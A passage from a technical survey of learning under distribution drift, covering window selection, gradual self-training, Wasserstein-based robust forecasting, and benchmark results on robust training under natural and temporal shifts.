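For a drift rate of Δ = 0.001, the best window is 63 examples and the error is 0.19. If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times as long and the error halves. Data older than the window do not help, however many there are. Philip Long proved in 1998 that classifiers can achieve an error of order $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$, where ν measures how flexible the classifiers are. He and Rakesh Barve had already shown that no method can guarantee a better order.

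Suppose a practitioner collects ten readings a year, each with a variance of 1, and their mean rises by 0.1 at the end of each year. She estimates the current mean by averaging the readings from the last $k$ years, including the current one. Her estimate has variance $1/(10k)$. The yearly means in the window are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on below the current mean, so the estimate is too low by $0.1(k-1)/2$ on average.

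| Years used | Variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.203 | 0.21 |

Three years is the best window. With ten years of data, the estimate is worse than with one.

A window gives full weight to a three-year-old reading and none to a slightly older one. Weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% on the last four years lower the error a little further, to 0.040. In *Don't Look Back in Anger*, Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025) derive optimal weights for data whose distribution moves by a limited Wasserstein distance each period. For steady drift and the distance $W_1$, the weights decrease linearly to zero with the age of the data. In their experiments, such weights did better than windows and exponential smoothing over a wide range of problems.

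### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The formula for the best window requires Δ, which practitioners rarely know and cannot estimate directly from one example per period. Mazzetto and Upfal avoid the problem by comparing windows with each other:

1. Start with the most recent example, so that $r=1$.
2. Compare the latest $r$ examples with the latest $2r$, by finding the candidate model whose average loss differs most between them.
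3. If the difference is no more than four times the sampling error for $r$ examples, double $r$ and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, keep the current $r$.

Doubling the window reduces the sampling error and adds drift error only as far as the original and doubled windows differ. If they clearly differ, the distribution must already have moved by more than the sampling error, so a longer window could not be much better. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best window's error bound, apart from a very slowly growing term.

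For classifiers, step 2 is an ordinary training problem. The practitioner flips the labels of the newer half of the $2r$ examples and trains on all of them. If the relationship between inputs and labels is the same in both halves, the flipped labels contradict the others and no classifier does much better than chance. A low training error therefore reveals drift. Finding the best classifier exactly is too slow for many kinds of model, but an approximate search still gives a guarantee, though a weaker one.

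The adaptive method can also do better than a method that knows Δ, because the error depends on how far the current distribution is from the earlier ones rather than on the sum of the yearly changes. Suppose the mean alternately rises and falls by 0.1 each year. The yearly drift is the same as before, but a ten-year average is off by only 0.05, and its mean squared error is 0.0125. A practitioner who knew only the yearly drift would average three years of data and have a mean squared error of 0.034.

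Steady drift is harder to notice. In the example with the rising mean, the averages of the last $r$ and the last $2r$ years differ by $0.05r$, with a standard error of $0.22/\sqrt r$. The difference is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.16 for two years against four, and 0.20 with a standard error of 0.11 for four against eight. A simplified version of the algorithm that stops when the difference exceeds two standard errors would usually end with four or eight years, though the best window is three. At eight years the mean squared error is 0.135.

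Later work has relaxed several of the original method's requirements. One was that the user must know in advance how quickly the sampling error falls. For a distribution over distinct outcomes, this means knowing how many outcomes are possible, and an online retailer with a changing catalogue doesn't know that. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) estimates the sampling error from the data instead, so new outcomes can appear and old ones can disappear.

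Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare decisions instead of distributions. They choose the longest window of past data whose solution does not perform significantly worse on any shorter window's data than the solution fitted to that shorter window. In one application, they decide how many nurses a hospital needs each week. On data from New York emergency departments, using records from more than six months back without any check cost twice as much as using only the previous week. The adaptive window reduced the cost by 3% to 64% relative to the alternatives they tried.

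All these methods average over a recent period, which treats it as constant. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses wavelets, which are short and long shapes that add up to the sequence, and discards the components too small to distinguish from noise. With flat steps, the simplest wavelets, the method matches the adaptive window's guarantee up to logarithmic factors. Smoother wavelets can also follow a trend. On a synthetic oscillating signal with little noise, they had a mean squared error of 0.007, against 0.511 for Mazzetto and Upfal's method. On a signal that jumped between two levels, the advantage was smaller, and it reversed when the noise was strong and its size unknown.

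The limit of order $\Delta^{1/3}$ is itself a worst-case result, since it applies to the least favourable sequence of small changes. The error can be smaller when the changes are predictable. If the mean rises by the same amount every year, fitting a straight line to all ten years estimates the current mean with an error of 0.035, which is lower than for any window. More old data would reduce the error further.

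### Following the drift without labels

Retraining on recent data requires recent labels, but often only the inputs arrive. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, study a method in which the model labels the new data itself:

1. Train a classifier on labelled data from the first period.
2. Use it to label the inputs of the next period.
3. Train a new classifier on those labels, with regularisation so that it keeps a wide margin.
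4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the present.

Suppose a sensor on a production line reads −1 for faulty parts and 1 for sound ones. The boundary with the widest margin is at 0. The readings then rise by 0.5 a month. After one month, faulty parts read −0.5 and sound parts 1.5. The old boundary still labels them all correctly, and a classifier trained on these labels has its boundary at 0.5. After four months of retraining this way, the boundary is at 2, halfway between the faulty parts at 1 and the sound ones at 3.

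A single large update in the fourth month fails because the original boundary at 0 labels every part as sound by then, and training on those labels cannot correct the mistake. No fixed classifier can be right throughout either, because a reading of 1 means a sound part at the start and a faulty one after four months. A worst-case method that chooses one model for the whole period must therefore make some errors. A model updated every month needs only a margin wider than one month's movement to avoid them.

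Regularisation moves the boundary. After the first month, the old boundary at 0 perfectly fits the labels it assigns, so training without regularisation need not change it.

Kumar and colleagues prove a bound for linear classifiers when the share of each class stays the same. Let ρ be the furthest that any example moves in one step, with each class moving separately, and let $1/R$ be the margin, which must be larger than ρ. If the initial loss is $\alpha_0$ and each step has $n$ unlabelled examples, the loss after $T$ steps is at most

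$$\left(\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\right)^{T+1}\left(\alpha_0+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\right),$$

up to a logarithmic factor. If a wide enough margin always separates the classes and data are unlimited, a classifier that starts without errors never makes any, like the one for the sensor. Otherwise the guarantee weakens quickly, because the factor in brackets is at least 2 and ten steps multiply the initial loss by more than 2,000. Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss really does double every two steps, until it reaches one half.

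The theorem relies on a loss that cannot exceed 1 for any example, which limits the influence of a few badly wrong labels. With the usual hinge loss, which has no upper limit, two small shifts can make the classifier wrong on every example.

Their experiments used two image collections. In one, MNIST digits gradually rotate from upright to about 60 degrees. The other contains portraits of American high-school pupils, and the task is to recognise the pupil's gender. The labelled portraits date from 1905 to 1935 and the test portraits from 1969 to 1973.

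| Method | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final period only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all periods pooled | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The pooled method had the same intermediate images, so the improvement comes from using them in order. In a separate comparison, removing regularisation lowered the accuracy of gradual self-training from 83.8% to 45.8% on the digits and from 82.6% to 76.5% on the portraits.

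The steps also have to be small in how far each example moves, not just in total variation. Kumar and colleagues replaced the slow rotation with a growing share of digits already rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Each step was then small in total variation, but the images that changed moved a long way. Gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as adapting in one step.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one that grows linearly with the number of steps $T$. If consecutive distributions are a Wasserstein distance $\Delta$ apart on average and each step has $n$ examples, the final loss exceeds the initial loss by at most order $T\Delta + T/\sqrt n$, plus a term that shrinks as the total amount of data grows. The product $T\Delta$ is the length of the path from the first distribution to the last. More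 steps make each shift smaller but add errors from the model's own labels, so there is a best number of steps. In their experiments on four data sets, the error on the final period fell and then rose as the number of steps increased.

The linear bound does not by itself show that adaptation helps, because the classifier from the first period has a similar guarantee without any updates. Wang and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, the loss of any fixed classifier changes at most in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. The support for small steps comes from the margin argument and the experiments.

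Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* that real intermediate data may be missing or unhelpful, and they generate artificial data between the first distribution and the last. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), a single intermediate set of rotated digits helped most when its angle was near the midpoint, and adapting without an intermediate set gave worse results. Both approaches need inputs from the final distribution, so they cannot prepare a model in advance.

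Self-training also works only if the drift is detectable in the inputs. Unlabelled articles would contain no sign that the reader of property news had bought a home.

### A five-year forecast

Some decisions must last long after the practitioner makes them. In the earlier example of readings with a rising mean, suppose she must now choose a single forecast for a reading five years ahead, with squared loss. The current mean is 0. If the trend continues, the mean in five years will be 0.5 and the variance will still be 1.

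She could prepare for every distribution within a 2-Wasserstein distance ($W_2$) of 0.5. The distribution five years ahead lies on the edge of this set, because every value moves by 0.5. Under the current distribution, a forecast $a$ has a root mean square error of $\sqrt{1+a^2}$. As in linear regression, the adversary raises this error most by moving each reading away from $a$ in proportion to its error, which adds 0.5 to the root mean square error. The worst-case loss is therefore $(\sqrt{1+a^2}+0.5)^2$. It is smallest at $a=0$, so the minimax forecast is the current mean, and its worst-case loss is $1.5^2=2.25$.

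For any distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a forecast $a$ has an expected loss of $(m-a)^2+s^2$. If the trend continues, the minimax forecast of 0 has an expected loss of $0.25+1=1.25$, while the trend forecast of 0.5 has only the unavoidable variance of 1.00. If the trend reverses and the mean falls to −0.5, the trend forecast is off by 1 and its expected loss is 2.00, while the minimax forecast's is still 1.25.

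| Distribution in five years | Minimax forecast, 0 | Trend forecast, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend continues, mean 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Trend stops, mean 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Trend reverses, mean −0.5 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Worst in the set | 2.25 | 2.62 |

If the trend can only continue or reverse, following it has the lower expected loss when the probability that it continues is above 75%. This assumes that the practitioner knows the current mean and the trend. If she estimates both by fitting a line to ten years of readings, the loss under a continuing trend is 1.12 for the trend forecast and 1.28 for a forecast at the estimated current mean, a smaller gap than when both are known.

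### Implausible distributions and attackers

The certified 2.25 comes from a distribution whose mean is still 0 but whose readings all lie 1.5 times as far from the mean as before. Keehan and colleagues note that the means and standard deviations in such a set form a disc. Here the disc is centred at mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with radius 0.5. Drift moves the distribution sideways to the edge of the disc, whereas the worst case lies at the top.

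Removing implausible distributions and adding a direction have separate effects on the forecast and its certificate:

| Uncertainty set | Minimax forecast | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything within distance 0.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Mean between −0.5 and 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Mean between 0 and 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.25 | 1.06 |

Ruling out changes in spread makes the certificate much tighter but does not change the forecast. The forecast changes only if we know that the mean will not fall.

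Minimising the worst-case regret also reduces the influence of implausible distributions. Regret is the forecaster's loss minus the loss of someone who knew the distribution. In the example, that person would predict the mean and incur $s^2$, so the regret is $(m-a)^2$, which doesn't depend on the spread. The best forecast is still 0, with a certified regret of 0.25. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Linear-Quadratic Control under Distributional Drift*, argue for regret because a policy chosen for its worst-case cost can perform much worse under favourable distributions in exchange for a small gain under the worst one.

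They apply it to a trader who sells a million shares at about $100 each in 20 trades, while the distribution of price changes drifts. Their uncertainty set limits how quickly the distribution can change, and how far and for how long it can depart from its starting point. A policy that ignored uncertainty had a worst-case regret of $2.15 million over this set. A policy prepared for an unknown distribution that stays constant did slightly worse, at $2.26 million, although it did far better against the constant distributions it was designed for. The policy prepared for drift had a worst-case regret of $1.02 million, and it earned $0.13 million less than the first policy when nothing changed. These calculations, made within a model of the market, show that preparing for the wrong kind of change can lead to greater worst-case regret than ignoring uncertainty.

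The distributions that look implausible as drift are the relevant ones when there is an attacker, as in spam or fraud. An attacker who wants the forecast to fail, and can alter the readings by a limited average amount, would raise the high readings and lower the low ones, as in the worst case.

### Direction and abrupt breaks

The Wasserstein set includes a fall of 0.5 in the mean as well as a rise of 0.5, even though the mean has risen for ten years. Learning theory has used the direction of drift since at least 1997, when Yoav Freund and Yishay Mansour gave an algorithm for rapid drift in a constant direction.

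But trends break, and a hospital that extrapolated from its 2019 patient numbers would have been badly prepared for COVID-19. Even without such a break, a trend can be a poor guide. Baby and colleagues used their wavelets to choose between models that predict apartment prices in Dubai, where average prices moved abruptly between 2008 and 2023. The smoother wavelets, which are better at following trends, did worse than the wavelets made of flat steps in both versions of the test. In the five-year forecast, a symmetric set does 0.25 worse if the trend continues and 0.75 better if it reverses, so the choice depends on how reliable the trend has been in the data.

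However, a symmetric set does not protect against a large break. If the mean jumps by 3, the new distribution lies outside the set of radius 0.5, and the minimax forecast incurs a loss of 10, far above the certified bound of 2.25.

### A growing radius and intolerable failures

If the distribution can move by 0.1 a year, a set that must contain it after $h$ years needs a radius of $0.1h$, and the certified loss is $(1+0.1h)^2$. This is 1.21 after one year, 2.25 after five and 4.00 after ten. Under the steady trend, the minimax forecast's actual loss at the same points is 1.01, 1.25 and 2.00, so the gap between certified and actual loss grows.

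The radius grows in proportion to time because it covers the case where every yearly step goes in the same direction. If the steps are random, they partly cancel, and the typical distance after ten years is about 0.32 instead of 1. A radius of 0.32 would certify a loss of about 1.74. Keehan and colleagues allow for slower growth of this kind, but their guarantee does not directly apply to a random walk, because it can go further than its typical distance.

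A wide set can still be right when one failure is intolerable. Suppose the forecast is built into a sealed device that fails if the expected loss exceeds 1.5. If the trend has a 95% chance of continuing and a 5% chance of reversing, the trend forecast has an expected loss of 1.05 averaged over the two cases, against 1.25 for the forecast of 0. But the trend forecast also has a 5% chance of destroying the device, whereas the device survives in both cases with the forecast of 0. To certify this, the engineer has to exclude changes in spread, because the full Wasserstein set only guarantees a loss of at most 2.25. A worst-case criterion suits her problem, but she still needs a set that describes the possible changes well.

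### New data and delayed labels

In the minimax problem, the practitioner makes a single decision and learns nothing afterwards. If she instead makes a new forecast every year, she needs a radius of only 0.1 each time. If she forecasts the average of the last three years, her loss in the following year is about 1.07, however long the trend has lasted. A forecast that stayed at 0 would have a loss of 2.00 by the tenth year.

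DRO can use new data as it arrives. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization over Time* (2023) describes a method that solves the robust problem repeatedly while learning the distribution. But *Fast Online Distributionally Robust Optimization via Data Compression* (2025) notes that most research on uncertainty sets has concerned static settings, and that streaming data is difficult for Wasserstein DRO because the optimisation problem grows with every example.

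A model can adapt to drift only as quickly as evidence of the drift accumulates. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) notes that slow drift takes longer windows to detect than fast drift, and that most detectors leave the user to choose the window length. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), which forecasts the load on cloud computers, updates itself when it detects drift. Its developers examined 20 cases in which it did clearly worse than a naive forecast. Most often, the drift was gradual and the update came 30 to 50 steps after the drift began.

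Labels can take much longer to arrive. A bank that grants five-year loans may not know for years which of this year's borrowers will default. It can see from new applications whether its applicants have changed, but not whether similar applicants have become less likely to repay. If the relation between applicants' records and repayment can move by 0.1 a year, a bank that gets labels immediately has to prepare for a change of 0.1, while one that waits five years has to prepare for a change of 0.5.

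## How robust training performs on natural shifts

Researchers often test robust training on shifts they create themselves, such as adversarial perturbations or simulated snow. Natural shifts are a harder test, because nobody designed the method for that particular change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran such a test on 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 with some measure meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or data augmentation, and 30 trained on much more data.

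### Effective and relative robustness

Models that are more accurate on the standard test set are usually more accurate on shifted data as well. A new training method may therefore raise accuracy on shifted images only because it makes the model more accurate overall. A smaller drop in accuracy from standard to shifted data does not prove that the method improves robustness either, because a poor model has less accuracy to lose.

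Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Its effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$. To find β, they convert each accuracy $p$ to $\log(p/(1-p))$ and fit a straight line through the ordinary models. The fit is very close for ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating the procedure behind the original one ($r^2=1.00$). It is nearly as close for ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in a variety of scenes ($r^2=0.95$).

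Relative robustness compares a model $f'$ with the model $f$ that the same architecture gives without the robust training:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Suppose an ordinary network classifies 90% of standard images and 76% of shifted images correctly, and adversarial training changes these figures to 80% and 75%. If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically classify 65% of the shifted images correctly, the adversarially trained network has an effective robustness of 10 points. Its relative robustness is −1 point, because adversarial training lowered accuracy on the shifted images from 76% to 75%. The adversarially trained network loses much less accuracy under the shift than ordinary models with the same standard accuracy typically do, but the ordinary network is still the better choice for someone who only cares about the shifted images.

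### Adversarial training on video frames

This is roughly what happened on two tests made from videos. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) picked one frame from each of 3,139 videos, plus up to ten frames on either side of it (about 0.3 seconds each way). Four people checked the frames and discarded any that looked clearly different from the chosen one. A model's standard accuracy is its accuracy on the chosen frames. Its shifted accuracy is the share of videos for which it correctly classifies every frame that was kept.

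The shifted accuracy is a worst case over a small set of similar images. Shankar and colleagues note that replacing the neighbouring frames with all the perturbations inside a norm limit would give the usual measure of adversarial robustness. Of the natural shifts that Taori and colleagues studied, those between neighbouring frames are the closest to what adversarial training prepares models for.

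The videos come from two collections, which give the tests their names. The table shows averages for adversarially trained models, in percentage points:

| Measure | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Effective robustness, all architectures | +6.7 | +4.9 |
| Effective robustness, ResNet-50 only | +4.3 | +3.9 |
| Relative robustness, ResNet-50 only | −8.5 | −0.7 |

The study includes both ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common network. If the ordinary version lies on the trend line, the last two rows show how much adversarial training reduced accuracy and how much of that loss it recovered. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the loss of standard accuracy would by itself have lowered the shifted accuracy by 4.3 + 8.5 = 12.8 points, but the added stability recovered 4.3 of them, about a third. On YTBB-Robust, it recovered 3.9 of 4.6 points.

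A single pair of models shows the same pattern. On YTBB-Robust, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 57.0% of the chosen frames correctly and 43.8% in the worst case. The best adversarially trained ImageNet model of the time, which used a larger architecture, scored 53.6% and 43.2%. Its accuracy dropped by 10.4 points instead of 13.2, but was slightly lower on both measures.

Shankar and colleagues raised the worst-case accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 from 43.8% to 82.0% by training it further on frames from the same video collection. No robust training method came close to that gain, although part of it comes from learning the collection's categories, which are broader than ImageNet's.

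These tests also provide little evidence about drift. The frames are a fraction of a second apart, so the tests measure whether a model gives consistent answers about one scene, not whether it works on scenes that look different ten years later.

### Other shifts in photographs

Adversarial training usually did not help on image collections assembled differently from the original. Taori and colleagues checked whether models that resist synthetic changes also have effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation between the two was 0.24 for simulated corruptions such as noise and fog, and −0.05 for adversarial perturbations. Adversarial training even made models less robust to some synthetic changes that affect a whole image evenly, such as a loss of contrast.

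One exception is ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A network that combined adversarial training with a component for removing noise from its internal features did better there by both measures, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points. This may be because adversarial training discourages a network from relying on fine detail, and a painting changes an object's fine texture but keeps its shape. Training with a norm limit can therefore protect against a natural shift far outside that limit, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

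Training on more data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, training a network with an extra 300 million images reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness. Training on random subsets of ImageNet, some as small as 1/32 of the full set, changed accuracy but not effective robustness, so the variety of the images may matter more than their number.

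These results are from 2020, and later models train on much larger datasets. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) suggests that the basic pattern has lasted. It compares methods with and without pretraining on ImageNet. For one method that looks for features that stay stable across settings, pretraining raised accuracy from 57.6% to 80.8% on data with artificial shifts and from 48.9% to 65.9% on real-world data. Large general-purpose models did well on the artificial shifts, but their advantage was often limited on the real-world data.

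### Misleading features

Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on misleading features, such as the water behind a waterbird. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study when this happens. In their setup, a core feature always indicates the label, while a spurious feature usually agrees with the label in the training data but only half the time in the test data. They train a linear classifier, perturb the training data against it, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data.

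The effect depends on which feature separates the classes more clearly. Suppose the core feature averages 2 for one class and −2 for the other, the spurious feature averages 1 and −1, and both have noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the two features almost always agree, a good linear classifier weights core to spurious at about 2:1. An adversary with an L∞ limit of 0.5 moves both features towards the wrong class by that amount, so the first class's averages become 1.5 and 0.5. A classifier trained against this adversary uses weights of about 3:1, so it relies more on the core feature. If the averages are swapped, so that the spurious feature is the clearer one, the ratio changes from 1:2 to 1:3 and the classifier relies more on the spurious feature.

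Wang, Pan and Wang find that L∞ perturbations reduce reliance on the spurious feature in a wider range of cases when the correlation in the training data is only moderate. Ordinary adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations at every step, gave similar results. These experiments explain why adversarial training might help on one natural shift and hurt on another, but they all use synthetic data with known features, so the results can't be used to predict which will happen for a given collection of photographs.

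Training on perturbations that resemble the expected change can work better than adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that classifiers trained with learned models of natural variation, like those of Robey and colleagues, were as much as 20 to 30 points more accurate than adversarially trained classifiers in difficult natural conditions.

### DRO on tables of records

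Taori and colleagues could not test DRO because they knew of no ImageNet models trained with it. Evidence on DRO comes mainly from tabular data, such as census records and loan applications. The broadest test is *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), whose 2025 revision covers 8 data sets, 172 pairs of training and deployment distributions and 45 methods. The researchers ran 90,000 configurations, counting every combination of settings.

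In this comparison, the robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Within DRO, performance depended more on the type of model and how its settings were chosen than on the uncertainty set or its radius. The model types included neural networks and LightGBM, a method that adds up many small decision trees. DRO theory, however, concentrates on the uncertainty set and treats the model as given.

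Concept shift is one likely reason. The 2023 version of the study found that it was the main cause in at least 80% of the 169 pairs it examined with large drops in accuracy. DRO sets that reweight examples or move only their inputs can represent concept shift only to a limited extent, and a set large enough to include it also includes many changes that never occur.

To attribute a drop to one kind of shift, the study used the method of Cai and colleagues. Let $L_P(x)$ and $L_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss on input $x$ with labels from the training distribution $P$ and the deployment distribution $Q$. Let $S$ be a distribution over inputs that are common in both, with $s(x)$ proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. The change in expected loss is then the sum of three terms:

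$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[L_P]-\mathbb E_P[L_P]}_{\text{covariate shift}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[L_Q-L_P]}_{\text{concept shift}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[L_Q]-\mathbb E_S[L_Q]}_{\text{covariate shift}}.$$

The middle term compares the two losses on the same inputs, so only a change in the relation between input and label can affect it. Suppose 80% of a bank's past loan applicants have long credit histories and 20% have short ones, and its model has an error rate of 10% on the first group and 30% on the second. The overall error rate is 14%. Later, half the applicants have short histories and the error rate in that group rises to 40%, so the overall error rate is 25%. The shared distribution $S$ gives the two groups weights of 68% and 32%. The three terms are 2.3, 3.2 and 5.5 points, so concept shift accounts for 3.2 points of the 11-point increase, or 29%.

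The 2023 version included one pair separated by time, with training data from 2010 and test data from 2017. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and concept shift accounted for only 13% of the fall. In most other pairs, which mainly compared different places, concept shift accounted for most of the fall. If the 2010–2017 result held for gradual drift in general, it would favour methods that reweight inputs, but a single pair of years is not enough to establish that.

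### TableShift

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) reached a similar conclusion about robust methods on 15 tasks. The models were trained on some people or institutions and tested on others. A model predicting whether pupils would answer the next question correctly lost 34.5 points of accuracy at schools absent from its training data, while a model predicting incomes lost 1.3 points in a new region.

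Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, including DRO with a χ²-divergence, CVaR and group DRO. None consistently outperformed ordinary boosted decision trees. Some robust methods had smaller gaps between ordinary and shifted accuracy, but only because they were less accurate on ordinary data, not because they were more accurate on shifted data. Judged by the gap alone, they would have looked successful, as would the adversarially trained models on video frames.

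The comparison puts DRO at a disadvantage because the DRO methods trained a simple neural network, while the strongest ordinary methods used decision trees. The effect of the training objective therefore can't be separated from the effect of the model. Gardner and colleagues tried a few combinations of robust objectives with other neural networks, but these did not change the overall result.

The other disadvantage is that they chose each method's settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, which tends to favour a small radius. However, this procedure is fairly realistic, because data from the deployment distribution are often unavailable in practice.

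TableShift's results seem to conflict with those of Wang, Liu and colleagues on which shifts do most damage. In TableShift, the gap in accuracy correlated with the change in how often each label occurs (0.71), but had no clear relation to measures of covariate or concept shift. Ordinary accuracy and the change in label frequency together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy under shift.

The two findings need not conflict. If people with identical records become less likely to have a job, concept shift has occurred, and the share of employed people falls too. A change in label frequencies can therefore result from concept shift, covariate shift or both. But methods designed for changes in label frequencies did not close the gaps either, and often lowered accuracy on both kinds of data.

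None of TableShift's 15 tasks involves a shift over time. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) contrasts TableShift with TabReD, a later benchmark whose developers argue that all tabular data have a temporal aspect and that researchers should split them by date. A method that fails at new schools might still work at the same schools a year later, because the shift is likely to be smaller.

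### Group DRO on data that change over the years

The Wild-Time benchmark tests models on later data from the source they were trained on. Yao and colleagues chose data sets whose distribution changes gradually and on which models lose substantial accuracy. In the main test, a model trains on the earlier years and is not updated afterwards. For example, it learns to recognise pupils' gender from American yearbook portraits taken between 1930 and 1969, and is then tested on later portraits, taken up to 2013.

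Of the methods discussed here, Wild-Time includes only group DRO. Group DRO needs data divided into groups, but a stream of data has no natural boundaries, so Yao and colleagues treated overlapping windows of time as groups. Seven years of data and three-year windows give five groups: years 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–6 and 5–7. Training then raises the weight of whichever windows have the highest loss.

The table gives accuracy for five tasks. For mortality, it gives the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. The papers are from the preprint server arXiv.

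| Task | ERM, training years | ERM, later years | Group DRO, later years | Best method, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 77.1% | 84.3% |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 43.9% | 54.1% |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0% | 61.3% | 56.1% | 66.4% |
| Hospital mortality (AUC) | 90.9% | 72.9% | 76.9% | 78.0% |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% | 69.5% | 71.2% |
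| Subject of research papers | 53.8% | 45.9% | 39.1% | 50.4% |

Group DRO did worse than ERM on five of the six tasks. It also did worse on the same five tasks in the worst of the later periods, even though it optimises for the worst case rather than the average. On land use, for instance, its accuracy in the worst year was 36.6%, compared with 46.0% for ERM.

One possible explanation is that the groups are past time windows, so the uncertainty set contains only mixtures of those windows. A future year with new hairstyles or new research topics is not such a mixture. The window with the highest loss may also be an old one with poor photographs, in which case training concentrates on the data least like the future.

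Part of the deficit may come from the training schedule rather than the worst-case objective. Yao and colleagues trained their version of group DRO period by period. On land use, it scored 43.9%, almost the same as the 44.3% for plain fine-tuning, which also trains period by period but has no worst-case objective. ERM, which trains on all years together, reached 54.1%. Separating the two effects would require a comparison in which only the objective differed.

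The one success, on hospital mortality, is also uncertain. Group DRO's AUC was 4 points higher than ERM's, but ERM's results had a standard deviation of 9 points over three training runs. In the worst period, the advantage was 5.6 points. The gain could be real, but three runs are too few to tell. The yearbook results varied almost as much, so group DRO's 2.4-point deficit there is no stronger evidence.

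On the readmission and research-paper datasets, the best method trained on one period after another while limiting changes to the parameters that mattered for earlier periods. Training in time order gives recent data more influence on the final model, which suits steady drift. On yearbook portraits, the best method averaged the model's parameters over the last part of training and used no information about time. No method was best on every dataset, and none came close to its accuracy on the training years.

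*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) added the preference for recent data directly by giving older examples exponentially smaller weights. Used as a fine-tuning step on the yearbook portraits, this weighting consistently improved the performance of a range of Wild-Time's methods on new data.

### What kind of drift the benchmarks contain

Accuracy may fall on later data because of drift or because the later examples are harder. *WILDS* (2020), an earlier benchmark that includes the satellite images, tried to separate these causes. It compared models trained on images from 2002 to 2013 with models trained on the same number of images, half of them from later years. The second set was more accurate on the later images, especially in the regions where models did worst, so much of the loss came from the shift. The first set's accuracy fell furthest in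 2017, the last year of the test.

On the portraits, however, accuracy did not fall steadily with time. Yao and colleagues found that models trained on portraits from before 1970 were more accurate on those from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986. Fashion can return to styles closer to the training data, and some years are easier to classify. An uncertainty set whose radius grows in proportion to time would allow for a larger shift in the 1990s than in the 1980s, even though these models were more accurate on the later portraits.

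The type of drift also differs between the tasks. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) reports that the portraits change smoothly and mostly in their inputs, whereas the satellite images combine changes over time with differences between places. But even the portraits may include some concept shift. If long hair mostly indicates a girl in one decade but is common among boys in another, the relation between hair length and the label changes. The six tasks therefore do not represent a single kind of gradual drift on which to rank the methods, and averaging over them would hide the differences that matter for choosing an uncertainty set.

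### Accuracy and decay in different architectures

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) tracked accuracy more closely by training a new model for every possible cut-off year. Each model is trained on all the data up to its cut-off and tested on all the other years. Decay is defined as the average accuracy in the cut-off year minus the average accuracy in later years. The table shows five of the 21 architectures tested on the portraits. A perceptron here is a network with no built-in information about how pixels are arranged, while a convolutional network detects local patterns anywhere in the image.

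| Architecture | Cut-off year | Later years | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 93% | 79.0% | 13.7 points |
| Small convolutional network | 87% | 74.7% | 12.3 points |
| Large perceptron | 85% | 72.7% | 12.2 points |
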